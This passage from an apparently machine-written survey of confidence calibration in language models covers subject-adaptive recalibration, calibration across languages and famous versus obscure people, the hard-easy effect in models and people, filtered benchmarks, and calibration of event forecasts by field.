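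ECE can also be too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never increases the true calibration error and can hide much of it, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one wide bin cancel. For an image classifier that they tested on 25,000 pictures, 15 bins suggested an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Noise thus tends to inflate the ECE of a small subject, while in a large pool, where there is little noise, the understatement can dominate. Both effects make the pool look better than its parts. (Corrections for the noise exist, and a later section applies them to comparisons across many tasks.)

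Li and colleagues address the small samples in a footnote, where they say that their experiments on XNLI, a larger dataset, confirm the finding. XNLI gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It covers ten genres, such as travel guides and speeches, each in 15 languages, for a total of 150 domains. But Li and colleagues don't report the ECE of individual XNLI domains, so any support from XNLI has to come from their attempt to correct the model's confidence for each domain.

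The difference found in an older comparison is less likely to be due to chance, because the study scored every token of a program and so had many more predictions. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) trained a small T5 model to translate sentences into programs. Its ECE was 0.01 on requests to a digital assistant and 0.08 on database queries. Cutting the assistant task's training data to the size of the database task's raised the assistant task's ECE only to 0.02.

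### A correction that adapts to the subject

A user who asks only about virology needs the model's confidence to match its accuracy on virology. They could correct the confidence themselves if they had enough virology questions with known answers, but few users do. Li and colleagues built a recalibrator that needs only a handful of questions from the new subject, without the answers.

A precision curve shows, for each confidence threshold, what share of the answers above that threshold are right. If the curve is at 0.9 for a threshold of 0.7, a user who keeps only answers with more than 70% confidence will find 90% of them right. Unlike ECE, the curve doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

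To train the recalibrator, Li and colleagues made 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, for example 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology. For each mixture, they randomly drew the number of subjects (five on average), the subjects themselves and their shares. They took 20 questions from the mixture, without answers, and computed its true precision curve from labelled data. Then they trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model, to predict the curve at ten thresholds from those 20 questions, and connected the points with straight lines. Training penalized overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate can cause wrong answers to be accepted.

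The user then looks up the lowest threshold at which the predicted precision reaches the target and discards the answers below it. The curve can also correct individual confidences. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.7, and 80% of them are right. Of these 100, 60 have a confidence above 0.8, and 90% of those 60 are right. The 40 answers in between then include 80 − 54 = 26 right ones, so their corrected confidence is 65%.

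Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 new mixtures. The table shows, for PaLM 2 Large (a Google model from 2023), how often each method found a threshold that gave 90% precision. Recall is the share of right answers that the threshold lets through. The XNLI columns use mixtures of ten domains that were not in the recalibrator's training data.

| Method | MMLU, target met | MMLU, recall | XNLI, target met | XNLI, recall |
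|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve for all data pooled | 64% | 0.88 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Average of the domains' curves | 78% | 0.84 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Curve from 20 labelled questions | 47% | 0.86 | 43% | 0.69 |
| Recalibrator | 85% | 0.80 | 74% | 0.67 |

Given 20 unlabelled questions, the recalibrator met the target on 85% of MMLU mixtures, compared with 64% for the pooled curve. It also did far better than a curve drawn from the same 20 questions with their answers, because 20 questions are too few to show how precision changes with confidence. With only five unlabelled questions, the recalibrator still met the target on 81% of mixtures.

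Much of the recalibrator's gain over the pooled curve comes from penalizing overestimates more than underestimates. When Li and colleagues penalized both equally, its success rate fell from 85% to 68%, not much above the pooled curve's 64%. The heavier penalty on overestimates helps the recalibrator meet the target more often, but it also makes it discard more answers, as its lower recall shows. In an extreme case, with LLaMA-65B and a target of 95%, the average of the subjects' curves met the target on 99% of mixtures but kept only 2% of the right answers. Still, the recalibrator seems to have learned something about the subjects, because its predicted curves on MMLU had only a third of the pooled curve's squared error (0.002 against 0.006).

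A missed precision target doesn't prove that the model is miscalibrated in a subject, either. Suppose that all the answers above a threshold of 0.7 have 82% confidence in one subject and 98% in another, and that the model is perfectly calibrated in both. With equal numbers of these answers from each subject, the pooled precision is 90%, but the precision in the first subject is 82%. The threshold misses a 90% target there because the model's confidence is correctly lower in that subject.

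ECE is more direct evidence. For PaLM 2 Large on MMLU, the average ECE over the mixtures was 0.063 without correction, 0.082 after correction with the pooled curve and 0.053 with the recalibrator. For LLaMA-65B, the figures were 0.109, 0.103 and 0.074. Correcting for the average made PaLM 2 Large's calibration worse and LLaMA-65B's only slightly better, while the recalibrator, which takes the subject into account, improved both.

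These MMLU results may still contain some noise. Li and colleagues kept the 20 questions shown for each test mixture out of training, but they don't mention doing the same for the other questions that determine its true curve. The recalibrator could therefore have learned that a model happened to do badly on these particular virology questions. The held-out XNLI domains are a stricter test, although the training data may well have included the same genres in other languages. On XNLI, the ECE was 0.064 without correction, 0.052 with the pooled curve and 0.049 with the recalibrator, so adapting to the domain lowered it by only 0.003. These results support Li and colleagues' claim that domains differ, but most of the error they corrected was common to all the domains.

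### The same questions in different languages

Translated exams allow a cleaner comparison, because the questions are the same in every language. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has about 12,000 in each of 29, with up to ten options per question. With so many questions, chance adds only about 0.01 to the ECE in each language.

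Huang and colleagues trained each of three small open models on three public collections of instructions and answers in widely used languages (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu 3). They measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on GlobalMMLU in six languages, before and after this instruction tuning.

| Language | Accuracy before tuning | ECE before tuning | ECE after Alpaca | ECE after OpenHermes | ECE after Tulu 3 |
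|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.092 |
| Spanish | 53% | 0.023 | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| French | 53% | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Arabic | 45% | 0.025 | 0.194 | 0.084 | 0.066 |
| Bengali | 38% | 0.027 | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.061 |
| Amharic | 29% | 0.055 | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.047 |

Before tuning, Llama was nearly calibrated in every language except Amharic, where its ECE was more than twice as high as in English. After tuning on Tulu 3, ECE was highest in English and lowest in Amharic. After tuning on Alpaca, it was highest in Bengali and Arabic. The questions were the same in all these tests, so which language had the least reliable confidence depended on the tuning data.

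The Tulu version got about 30% of the Amharic questions right, when guessing gets 25%, so its low ECE may simply come from giving each of the four options about the same probability. The low ECE therefore does not show that the model is most trustworthy in Amharic.

Instruction tuning usually worsened calibration on GlobalMMLU, though Huang and colleagues write that it did so in all languages. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, became much worse calibrated. After training on OpenHermes, its accuracy in Bengali rose from 30% to 33%, while its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.37. Their tables also show exceptions. Mistral 7B's ECE in Bengali fell from 0.070 to 0.042 with the same training data, and its average ECE over the languages of MMLU-ProX fell from 0.150 to 0.132.

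The study also tested label smoothing as a remedy. Normally, training pushes a model to give the correct next token a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target slightly and spreads the remainder evenly over all possible tokens, which discourages extreme confidence. For the OpenHermes version of Gemma, the average ECE on GlobalMMLU was 0.044 with 10% smoothing and 0.317 without it, with almost no loss of accuracy. In Bengali, the ECE was 0.046 with smoothing and 0.373 without. The smoothed training used no additional data in the less common languages, so both the overconfidence and the improvement from smoothing carried over from one language to another.

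### Famous and obscure people

Calibration can vary even between questions that differ only in a name. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral 7B when each of 5,000 people was born. They estimated its confidence by asking each question several times and using another language model to check how much the answers contradicted one another.

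Across all 5,000 people, this confidence was close to the share of right answers. It was better calibrated for well-known people than for obscure ones, measured by how many Wikipedia pages link to them. The differences between nationalities were larger. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set. These groups are smaller than the full set, so their curves are noisier. But noise should push a group's accuracy above or below its confidence at random, and the models were consistently more overconfident about obscure names when Chen and colleagues combined the birth dates with questions about company founders and song composers.

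Chen and colleagues measure such differences with the "grouping loss", which comes from splitting the Brier score further. Let C be the confidence, R the share of right answers among all those with that confidence, and Q the true chance that the answer to a particular question is right. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-R)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-Q)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(1-Q)\bigr].$$

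The first term is the calibration error. The second is the grouping loss, which is positive when questions with the same confidence have different chances of a right answer, for example because some are about famous people and others about obscure ones. The third is the uncertainty that remains even if someone knows each question's true chance, Q. Nobody can observe Q for a single question, so Chen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss from groups of questions. A decision tree forms these groups from the model's internal representation of each question.

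On the birth dates, the grouping loss was only about 0.001 on the usual Brier scale from 0 to 1. (Chen and colleagues' scores run from 0 to 2, so their figures are twice as large.) The loss is an average over everyone, so it can be this small even though calibration was very poor for two nationalities. For example, if one person in forty belongs to a group for which the model's accuracy is 20 points lower than for other people at the same confidence, the loss is about 0.025 × 0.2², which is also 0.001.

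The source of the confidence affected calibration far more than the group did. When Mistral stated its confidence in the birth dates as a number, the calibration error was about 0.70, or a typical gap of 83 percentage points. When the confidence was based on repeated answers, the error was 0.007, or a typical gap of 8 points.

Stated confidence also had the largest grouping loss, about 0.05 on questions about who composed a song. This means that songs with the same stated confidence typically differed by about 22 points in their chance of a right answer. Ordinary recalibration barely changed that loss, because it gives all answers with the same stated confidence the same corrected confidence. Chen and colleagues then fitted a separate correction for each of eight groups from the decision tree, which cut the grouping loss to less than 0.005 and improved the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.13. The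 gain was smaller in most of their other comparisons, and the separate corrections had no advantage on open-ended questions. Unlike Li and colleagues' recalibrator, this method needs labelled questions from every group.

Newer models can still be very overconfident about facts from many cultures. *MSQA* (2026) asked them short factual questions in several languages and compared their stated confidence with their accuracy. The ECE was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but an average error of 34 points is too large for that description. Errors this large can't be due to small samples. But each ECE pools all the languages, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from unfamiliar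 cultures and how much from questions that are hard in any language.

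## The same question at different levels of difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of subject by changing only the numbers in a question to make it easy or hard. The study covers 11 models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers preregistered their analysis plan.

### Guessing an age at death

In a test called LifeEval, each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, for an American man who has lived at least 25 years, a model might guess 78 and state a 35% probability that this is within five years of the truth.

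The questions don't refer to any real person, so a guess is neither right nor wrong. Instead, the researchers calculated its chance of being right from US life tables, which give the probability $q_i$ that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

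The product is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and the sum is the chance of dying at an age within the margin. This scoring departed from the registered plan, which was to mark each guess right or wrong, but it removes luck from the measured accuracy.

The study gives exact averages for the smallest and largest margins but shows those for the two middle margins only in a chart. If each margin has the same number of questions, the combined average for the middle two can be estimated from the overall figures.

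| Margin | Stated confidence | True chance | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 5 and 10 years together | about 64% | about 56% | about +8 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

From the smallest margin to the largest, the true chance rises by 82 points but stated confidence rises by only 46. A straight line through these two results has a slope of 0.56, and on it stated confidence changes from too high to too low where the true chance is about 66%. The line gives a confidence of 60% at the middle margins, where the actual figure is 64%. On a line bent to pass through the middle margins too, the change comes at about 70%.

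Someone who tested only the 20-year margin would conclude that these models are underconfident and might raise their confidences, which would make the 1-year answers even more overconfident. Lowering all the estimates often removed much of the error in the census and hospital predictions, but here the easy and hard questions need corrections in opposite directions.

### How much confidence responds to difficulty

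The averages hide large differences between models. The researchers defined a question's difficulty as one minus the chance of success of the best possible guess, and measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. (This reading assumes that the models' guesses are close to the best possible, and they were. The best guesses would have been right 57% of the time, and the models' guesses about 53%.)

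| Model | Type | True chance | Stated confidence | ECE | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54% | 57% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 54% | 53% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 54% | 64% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
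| GPT-4o | Chat | 55% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53% | 64% | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 54% | 72% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53% | 80% | 0.27 | 1.00 |

All the models except the smallest Llama were about equally accurate, so they differed mainly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80% at every level of difficulty. As with a constant forecast, no remapping of its confidences could make them vary with difficulty.

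The study's reasoning models, which their developers market as working through a problem before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The classes are loose, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model, but its confidence responded to difficulty about as well as o3's.

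The life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the short reasoning given with each answer for signs of specific table values. There was strong evidence in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. On the answers with no such evidence, the coefficient was still 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3. Memorized tables therefore can't explain Claude Sonnet 3.7's advantage over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gave too few answers without signs of the tables to tell whether memorization explains their results.

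### Exam questions that don't reveal their difficulty

The difficulty of a LifeEval question is visible in its wording, since a margin of one year is narrower than a margin of 20. Exam questions rarely include such a clue, so a model may make a mistake in its reasoning without any sign that the question was hard.

The same study tested the 11 models on four sets of ordinary questions. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, SciQ has science questions, and the other two sets come from the reading section of the SAT and the logic puzzles of the LSAT. The SAT and LSAT are the US admission tests for college and law school. The table shows the models' average results.

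| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| SAT reading | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| SciQ | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

The models were most overconfident on the hardest set and underconfident on the two easiest, except Llama 3.1 8B, which was slightly overconfident on both. The study's overall signed gap of +9 points would therefore have been smaller with more reading passages and fewer trivia questions.

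The 59% average on the LSAT puzzles combines two groups of models with very different scores. Seven models got between 29% and 45% right, averaging 37%, with a mean confidence of 78%. The other four got about 96% right, with a mean confidence of 94%. All the models were given the same puzzles, so how hard a question is depends on the model. The weaker group's accuracy was 59 points lower than the stronger group's, but its mean confidence was only 16 points lower.

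Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was in the weak group, was well calibrated on LifeEval, with an ECE of 0.04, but on the LSAT puzzles it stated 81% confidence and got 42% right. It could evidently lower its confidence when a question required a narrow guess, but not enough when its reasoning failed. Good calibration on LifeEval is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on tasks where the difficulty is hidden.

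These four sets differ in more than difficulty. On BoolQ the models gave one confidence for their answer, while on the other three they gave a probability for every option, which may spread their confidence out. But this difference can't explain the contrast between the LSAT puzzles and SAT reading, which used the same kind of request. The researchers also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This removed 144 of the 230 LSAT puzzles, and the rest may not be typical.

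The study's remaining set, HaluEval, provides little evidence about difficulty. The researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told each model that it had written them. Accuracy was therefore fixed at 52% for every model, while confidence ranged from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. These confidence figures show how readily a model accepts a false answer presented as its own.

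All 11 models are now old, but GPT-5.2's results on questions from many cultures suggest that newer models can still be very overconfident when questions are hard for them.

### The hard-easy effect in people

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a typical experiment, they choose between two answers to a general knowledge question and state their confidence, from 50% to 100%. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident on easier sets, according to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000). *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that people also overestimate their overall performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

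The effect requires only that confidence rise more slowly than accuracy as questions get easier. If confidence rises by b points for each point of accuracy across several sets of questions, the signed gap changes by b − 1 points, so overconfidence shrinks whenever b is less than 1. In LifeEval, b was about 0.56 for the average of the models. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges show it almost always.

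Psychologists disagreed about why people's confidence responds too little to difficulty. Some blamed biased thinking, such as remembering mainly the evidence for the answer already chosen. Others argued that random error is enough to explain it. Suppose someone answers 500 easy questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, and 500 hard ones, each with a 60% chance. They can tell the easy questions from the hard ones, but one time in five they state the other group's percentage as their confidence.

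| | States 90% | States 60% | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy questions (90% right) | 400 | 100 | 84% |
| 500 hard questions (60% right) | 100 | 400 | 66% |
| Share of these answers that are right | 84% | 66% | |

When the answers are grouped by difficulty, this person is underconfident by 6 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 6 on the hard ones. When the same 1,000 answers are grouped by stated confidence, the person is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. Over all the answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three earlier studies and likewise found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on the method of analysis.

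Luck in the choice of questions can also create a hard-easy effect. Suppose a person knows 75% of the answers in every subject and always states 75% confidence. They might score 70% on a short test that happens to include more questions they can't answer, and look overconfident, then score 80% on another and look underconfident. Researchers use the same score to classify a test as hard or easy and to calculate overconfidence (stated confidence minus accuracy), so an unlucky choice of questions makes the test look harder than it is and the person look more overconfident than they are.

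The size of this effect is easy to work out for a person whose average confidence matches their true accuracy in every subject. Let V be the variance of true accuracy across subjects and E the variance that luck adds to the test scores. When someone plots the signed gap against measured accuracy, the slope is

$$-\frac{E}{V+E},$$

although it would be zero without luck. If accuracy averages 75% and truly varies between subjects by a standard deviation of 8 points, tests of 50 questions give a slope of about −0.37. With 1,000 questions per subject the slope is only −0.03. There is a simple remedy, which Juslin and colleagues borrowed from a 1999 study. It splits the questions in two, measures difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other. This works equally well for language models.

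Juslin and colleagues applied two corrections to 17 data sets from their own laboratory. Before correction, the slope was −0.63. Splitting the questions brought it to −0.42. They also allowed for random error near the ends of the confidence scale, where a person who is certain can err only downwards and a person who is guessing only upwards. With both corrections, the slope was −0.20, which is not reliably different from zero. They warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when the two are combined. But their results show that much of the hard-easy effect in people may come from how researchers measured it.

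These explanations don't account for most of the effect in LifeEval. The life tables give the true chance of success, so luck can't distort the accuracy. Random error near the ends of the scale is probably too small to explain it. Juslin and colleagues estimated that the random error in people's stated probabilities has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If a model had errors of that size, with negative values set to zero, a true chance of 9.6% would become a mean confidence of about 12%, but the models' mean was 34%. Rounding can't be the main reason either. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, but rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points.

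The study attributes the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Averaging several answers to the same question can reduce random noise, but it wouldn't help Claude Haiku 3, whose mean confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Overconfidence on hard questions does users the same harm whatever its cause, but the cause determines which remedies can work.

### Trick questions

Rome is farther north than New York, but most people get this wrong when asked. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that general knowledge tests contain too many questions like this one. People answer with rules of thumb that usually work, and their confidence reflects how often those rules succeed in everyday life. If the rules fail on an unusually large share of a test's questions, people score badly and look overconfident, even if their confidence would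 be accurate on typical questions.

Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 80 German students two kinds of questions. One set had 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, using every pair from a random sample of 25 large cities. On the general knowledge questions, the students were 67% confident on average but got 53% right. On the city pairs they got 72% right, and their overconfidence nearly disappeared.

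The students seem to have known that tests contain tricky questions. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked them how many of their last 50 answers were right, their estimates for the general knowledge set were only about one answer too low on average. For the randomly chosen city pairs, their estimates were about nine answers too low, as if they were expecting tricky questions that weren't there.

Two other psychologists, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, objected that the city questions were simply easier, so the ordinary hard-easy effect could explain the difference. Juslin and colleagues checked this using later studies. In 95 data sets with selected questions, people's mean confidence was 73% and their accuracy 64%. In 35 data sets with randomly sampled questions, mean confidence was again 73%, but accuracy was 72%. Among hard sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points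 with selected questions and 5 points with random ones. So how the questions are chosen matters even at equal difficulty, although people were still overconfident on hard questions sampled at random.

### Benchmarks made of questions that models fail

Some developers of language model tests keep questions that existing models get wrong, so that the test stays difficult for longer. Gigerenzer and colleagues' argument implies that this can make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

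Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a stated confidence of 80% on each and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If a developer makes a new test from only the 200 it got wrong, and the same model gives the same answers with the same confidence, it will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on that test.

Filtering can also affect the measured calibration of a model that played no part in it, because different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose a second model also states 80% confidence on every question and gets 800 of the 1,000 right, but fails 120 of the 200 questions that the first model failed. Its accuracy on the filtered test is 40%, so it looks overconfident by 40 points. On the 800 discarded questions it gets 720 right, or 90%, and is underconfident by 10 points. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would get 80% right on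 the filtered test and remain calibrated.

Filtering can explain only so much overconfidence, however. Assume that a model is calibrated on the full pool with accuracy A, that it has the same average confidence on the kept questions, and that the developer keeps a share s of the pool. At worst, all the model's mistakes are among the kept questions. If these are numerous enough to hold all of the mistakes, the signed gap on the filtered test is at most

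$$(1-A)\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right).$$

If a model answers 80% of the pool correctly, keeping half the questions can create a gap of up to 20 points, and keeping a fifth can create one of up to 80. Calibration results would therefore be easier to interpret if developers published the share of questions they kept. Better still, they could also test models on a random sample of the discarded questions.

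Overconfidence on a filtered test still matters to anyone whose questions resemble the test. For example, a company might send requests to a small model first and use a larger one only when the small model's answer fails a check. The larger model then receives mostly questions the small model got wrong, and its confidence on them may be much too high even if it would be well calibrated across all the company's requests.

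## The same yes-or-no forecast in different fields

"Will the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by December?" and "Will Arsenal win on Saturday?" come from different fields but have the same form. Each names an event and a deadline, and a model answers with the probability that the event will happen. The model can't have memorized the outcome, as it might have for an exam question or a public data table, because the outcome didn't exist when its developers trained it.

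Calibration may well vary between fields, but the evidence for this is weaker than for variation between census targets or levels of exam difficulty. Most studies report one calibration figure for all fields together, and those that separate the fields have few questions in each.

### How researchers run the tests

Many of the questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 80 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 80%.

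In a live test, models answer before anyone knows the outcome. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which adds 20 events a day from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Every model receives the same news snippets and current market prices, then gives a probability for each possible outcome. Each model forecasts again whenever half the remaining time has passed. Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts from the last three hours, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

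*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, argues that supplying the search results removes what may be the most important part of the task. It also criticizes the use of questions with little practical relevance, such as questions about chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in the Metaculus AI tournaments.

An easier method is to use events that have already happened, but after the models' training data ends. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) did this with KalshiBench, 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. The method depends on getting the dates right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and counted events from June 30, 2025 onwards as unseen. But the paper lists January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet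 4.6's training data, so that data may have included some of the outcomes.

### Why the share of "no" outcomes matters

Most events that people ask about don't happen, so a model with no forecasting ability can score well on many question sets by calling events unlikely. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to answer this way.

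A forecaster who states the base rate $\bar{y}$ every time gets a Brier score of $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. If C is the stated probability and R is how often events with that probability happen, a model's Brier score can be compared with this one by writing it as

$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-R)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-\bar{y})^2\bigr] + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

The Brier score combines three terms. The first is the calibration error, the second improves the score when the model separates likely events from unlikely ones, and the third is the score of a constant forecaster that always gives the base rate. If a model scores worse than the constant forecaster, its calibration error must be at least as large as the difference, because the second term can only improve the score. Readers can use this to find a minimum calibration error when a study reports Brier scores by field but not calibration.

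Nel is one of these. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5 with a constant forecast in the five largest fields for which Nel reports the model's score.

| Field | Questions | Share of "yes" | Constant forecast's Brier score | Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 83 | 35% | 0.227 | 0.193 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.165 | 0.172 |
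| Mentions (will someone say a certain word?) | 19 | 37% | 0.233 | 0.357 |
| Crypto | 11 | 27% | 0.198 | 0.240 |

Claude's lowest Brier score in the table is on elections, but a constant forecast of 21% would have done slightly better. Always answering "no" would have been right 79% of the time, compared with Claude's 75%. On sport and entertainment, Claude beat the constant forecast. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, which uses a base rate that nobody knows exactly beforehand.

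On the "mentions" questions, the excess over the constant forecast is 0.124, which implies a typical gap of at least 35 points between Claude's probabilities and how often the events happened. With only 19 questions, though, some of that gap could be due to chance.

### Calibration in six fields

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) reports ECE for each of six fields, with 25 questions per field. Four models answered questions about events from January to July 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. Each cell gives the ECE without news, then with it.

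| Field | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.20 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.35 |
| Finance | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.23 |
| Geopolitics | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.54 |
| Politics | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Sport | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.33 → 0.19 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.49 → 0.26 |
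| Technology | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.27 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.53 |

Without news, the models' ranking changes from field to field. Claude had the highest ECE in finance and the lowest in entertainment. Geopolitics was GPT-5's best field and DeepSeek-R1's worst.

Much of this variation could be chance. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.2 on 25 questions if its probabilities were evenly spread over ten bins. Without news, GPT-5's ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, so it could be equally well calibrated in every field.

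Outcomes within a field may also depend on one another. For example, one market crash can decide several finance questions. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces 25 questions to about seven.

GPT-4.1's errors are too large to be due to chance, but they probably come from a misunderstanding about what the confidence number means. Karkar and Chopra asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence from 0 to 1, then scored the confidence as the probability of "yes". A model that answers "no" with 90% confidence gives the event a 10% chance, but this scoring treats it as 90%.

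This must have happened, or some of GPT-4.1's answers must have contradicted its probabilities, because its Brier score in geopolitics is too high for its accuracy. It got 88% of the questions right. If its probabilities matched its answers, the squared error would be at most 0.25 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The reported score is 0.40. Karkar and Chopra use the number both ways in their examples. They describe a "no" with 0.85 as highly confident, but a "no" with 0.34 makes sense only if 0.34 is the probability of "yes". DeepSeek-R1's poor result in geopolitics may have the same cause.

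Li, Li and Cong have more questions in most fields but report only Brier scores for each field. Claude Opus 4.6 scored worst on geopolitics (0.229) among the fields with at least 20 questions. The older Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on the same 34 questions, its best result. On the 178 questions about crypto, the two models were almost equal (0.165 and 0.164). Both models faced the same base rate, so the gap in geopolitics must come from calibration or discrimination, though 34 questions is a small sample. Comparing fields is harder because Li, Li and Cong don't give each field's base rate. Opus 4.6 did much better on weather (0.129) than on sport (0.208), but that may only be because more weather questions ended in "no".

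The models may also forecast further ahead in some fields than in others. Yang and colleagues found that Brier scores generally improved as an event approached. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a study of AI models that trade on these markets, notes that many weather contracts are short-lived.

Models could remember relevant history better in some fields than in others. When Yang and colleagues asked about 100 past events, the models recalled entertainment most reliably and often misremembered weather and politics. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each forecast, they checked whether the model correctly remembered the outcomes of the ten most similar past events. Compared with a partly correct memory, each wrong memory was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in the forecast's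 squared error, and each missing memory with an increase of about 0.007. These are correlations, and Bhaskara and colleagues warn that gaps in the training data could cause both the faulty recall and the poor forecasts. The study also measured overall forecast error, not calibration.

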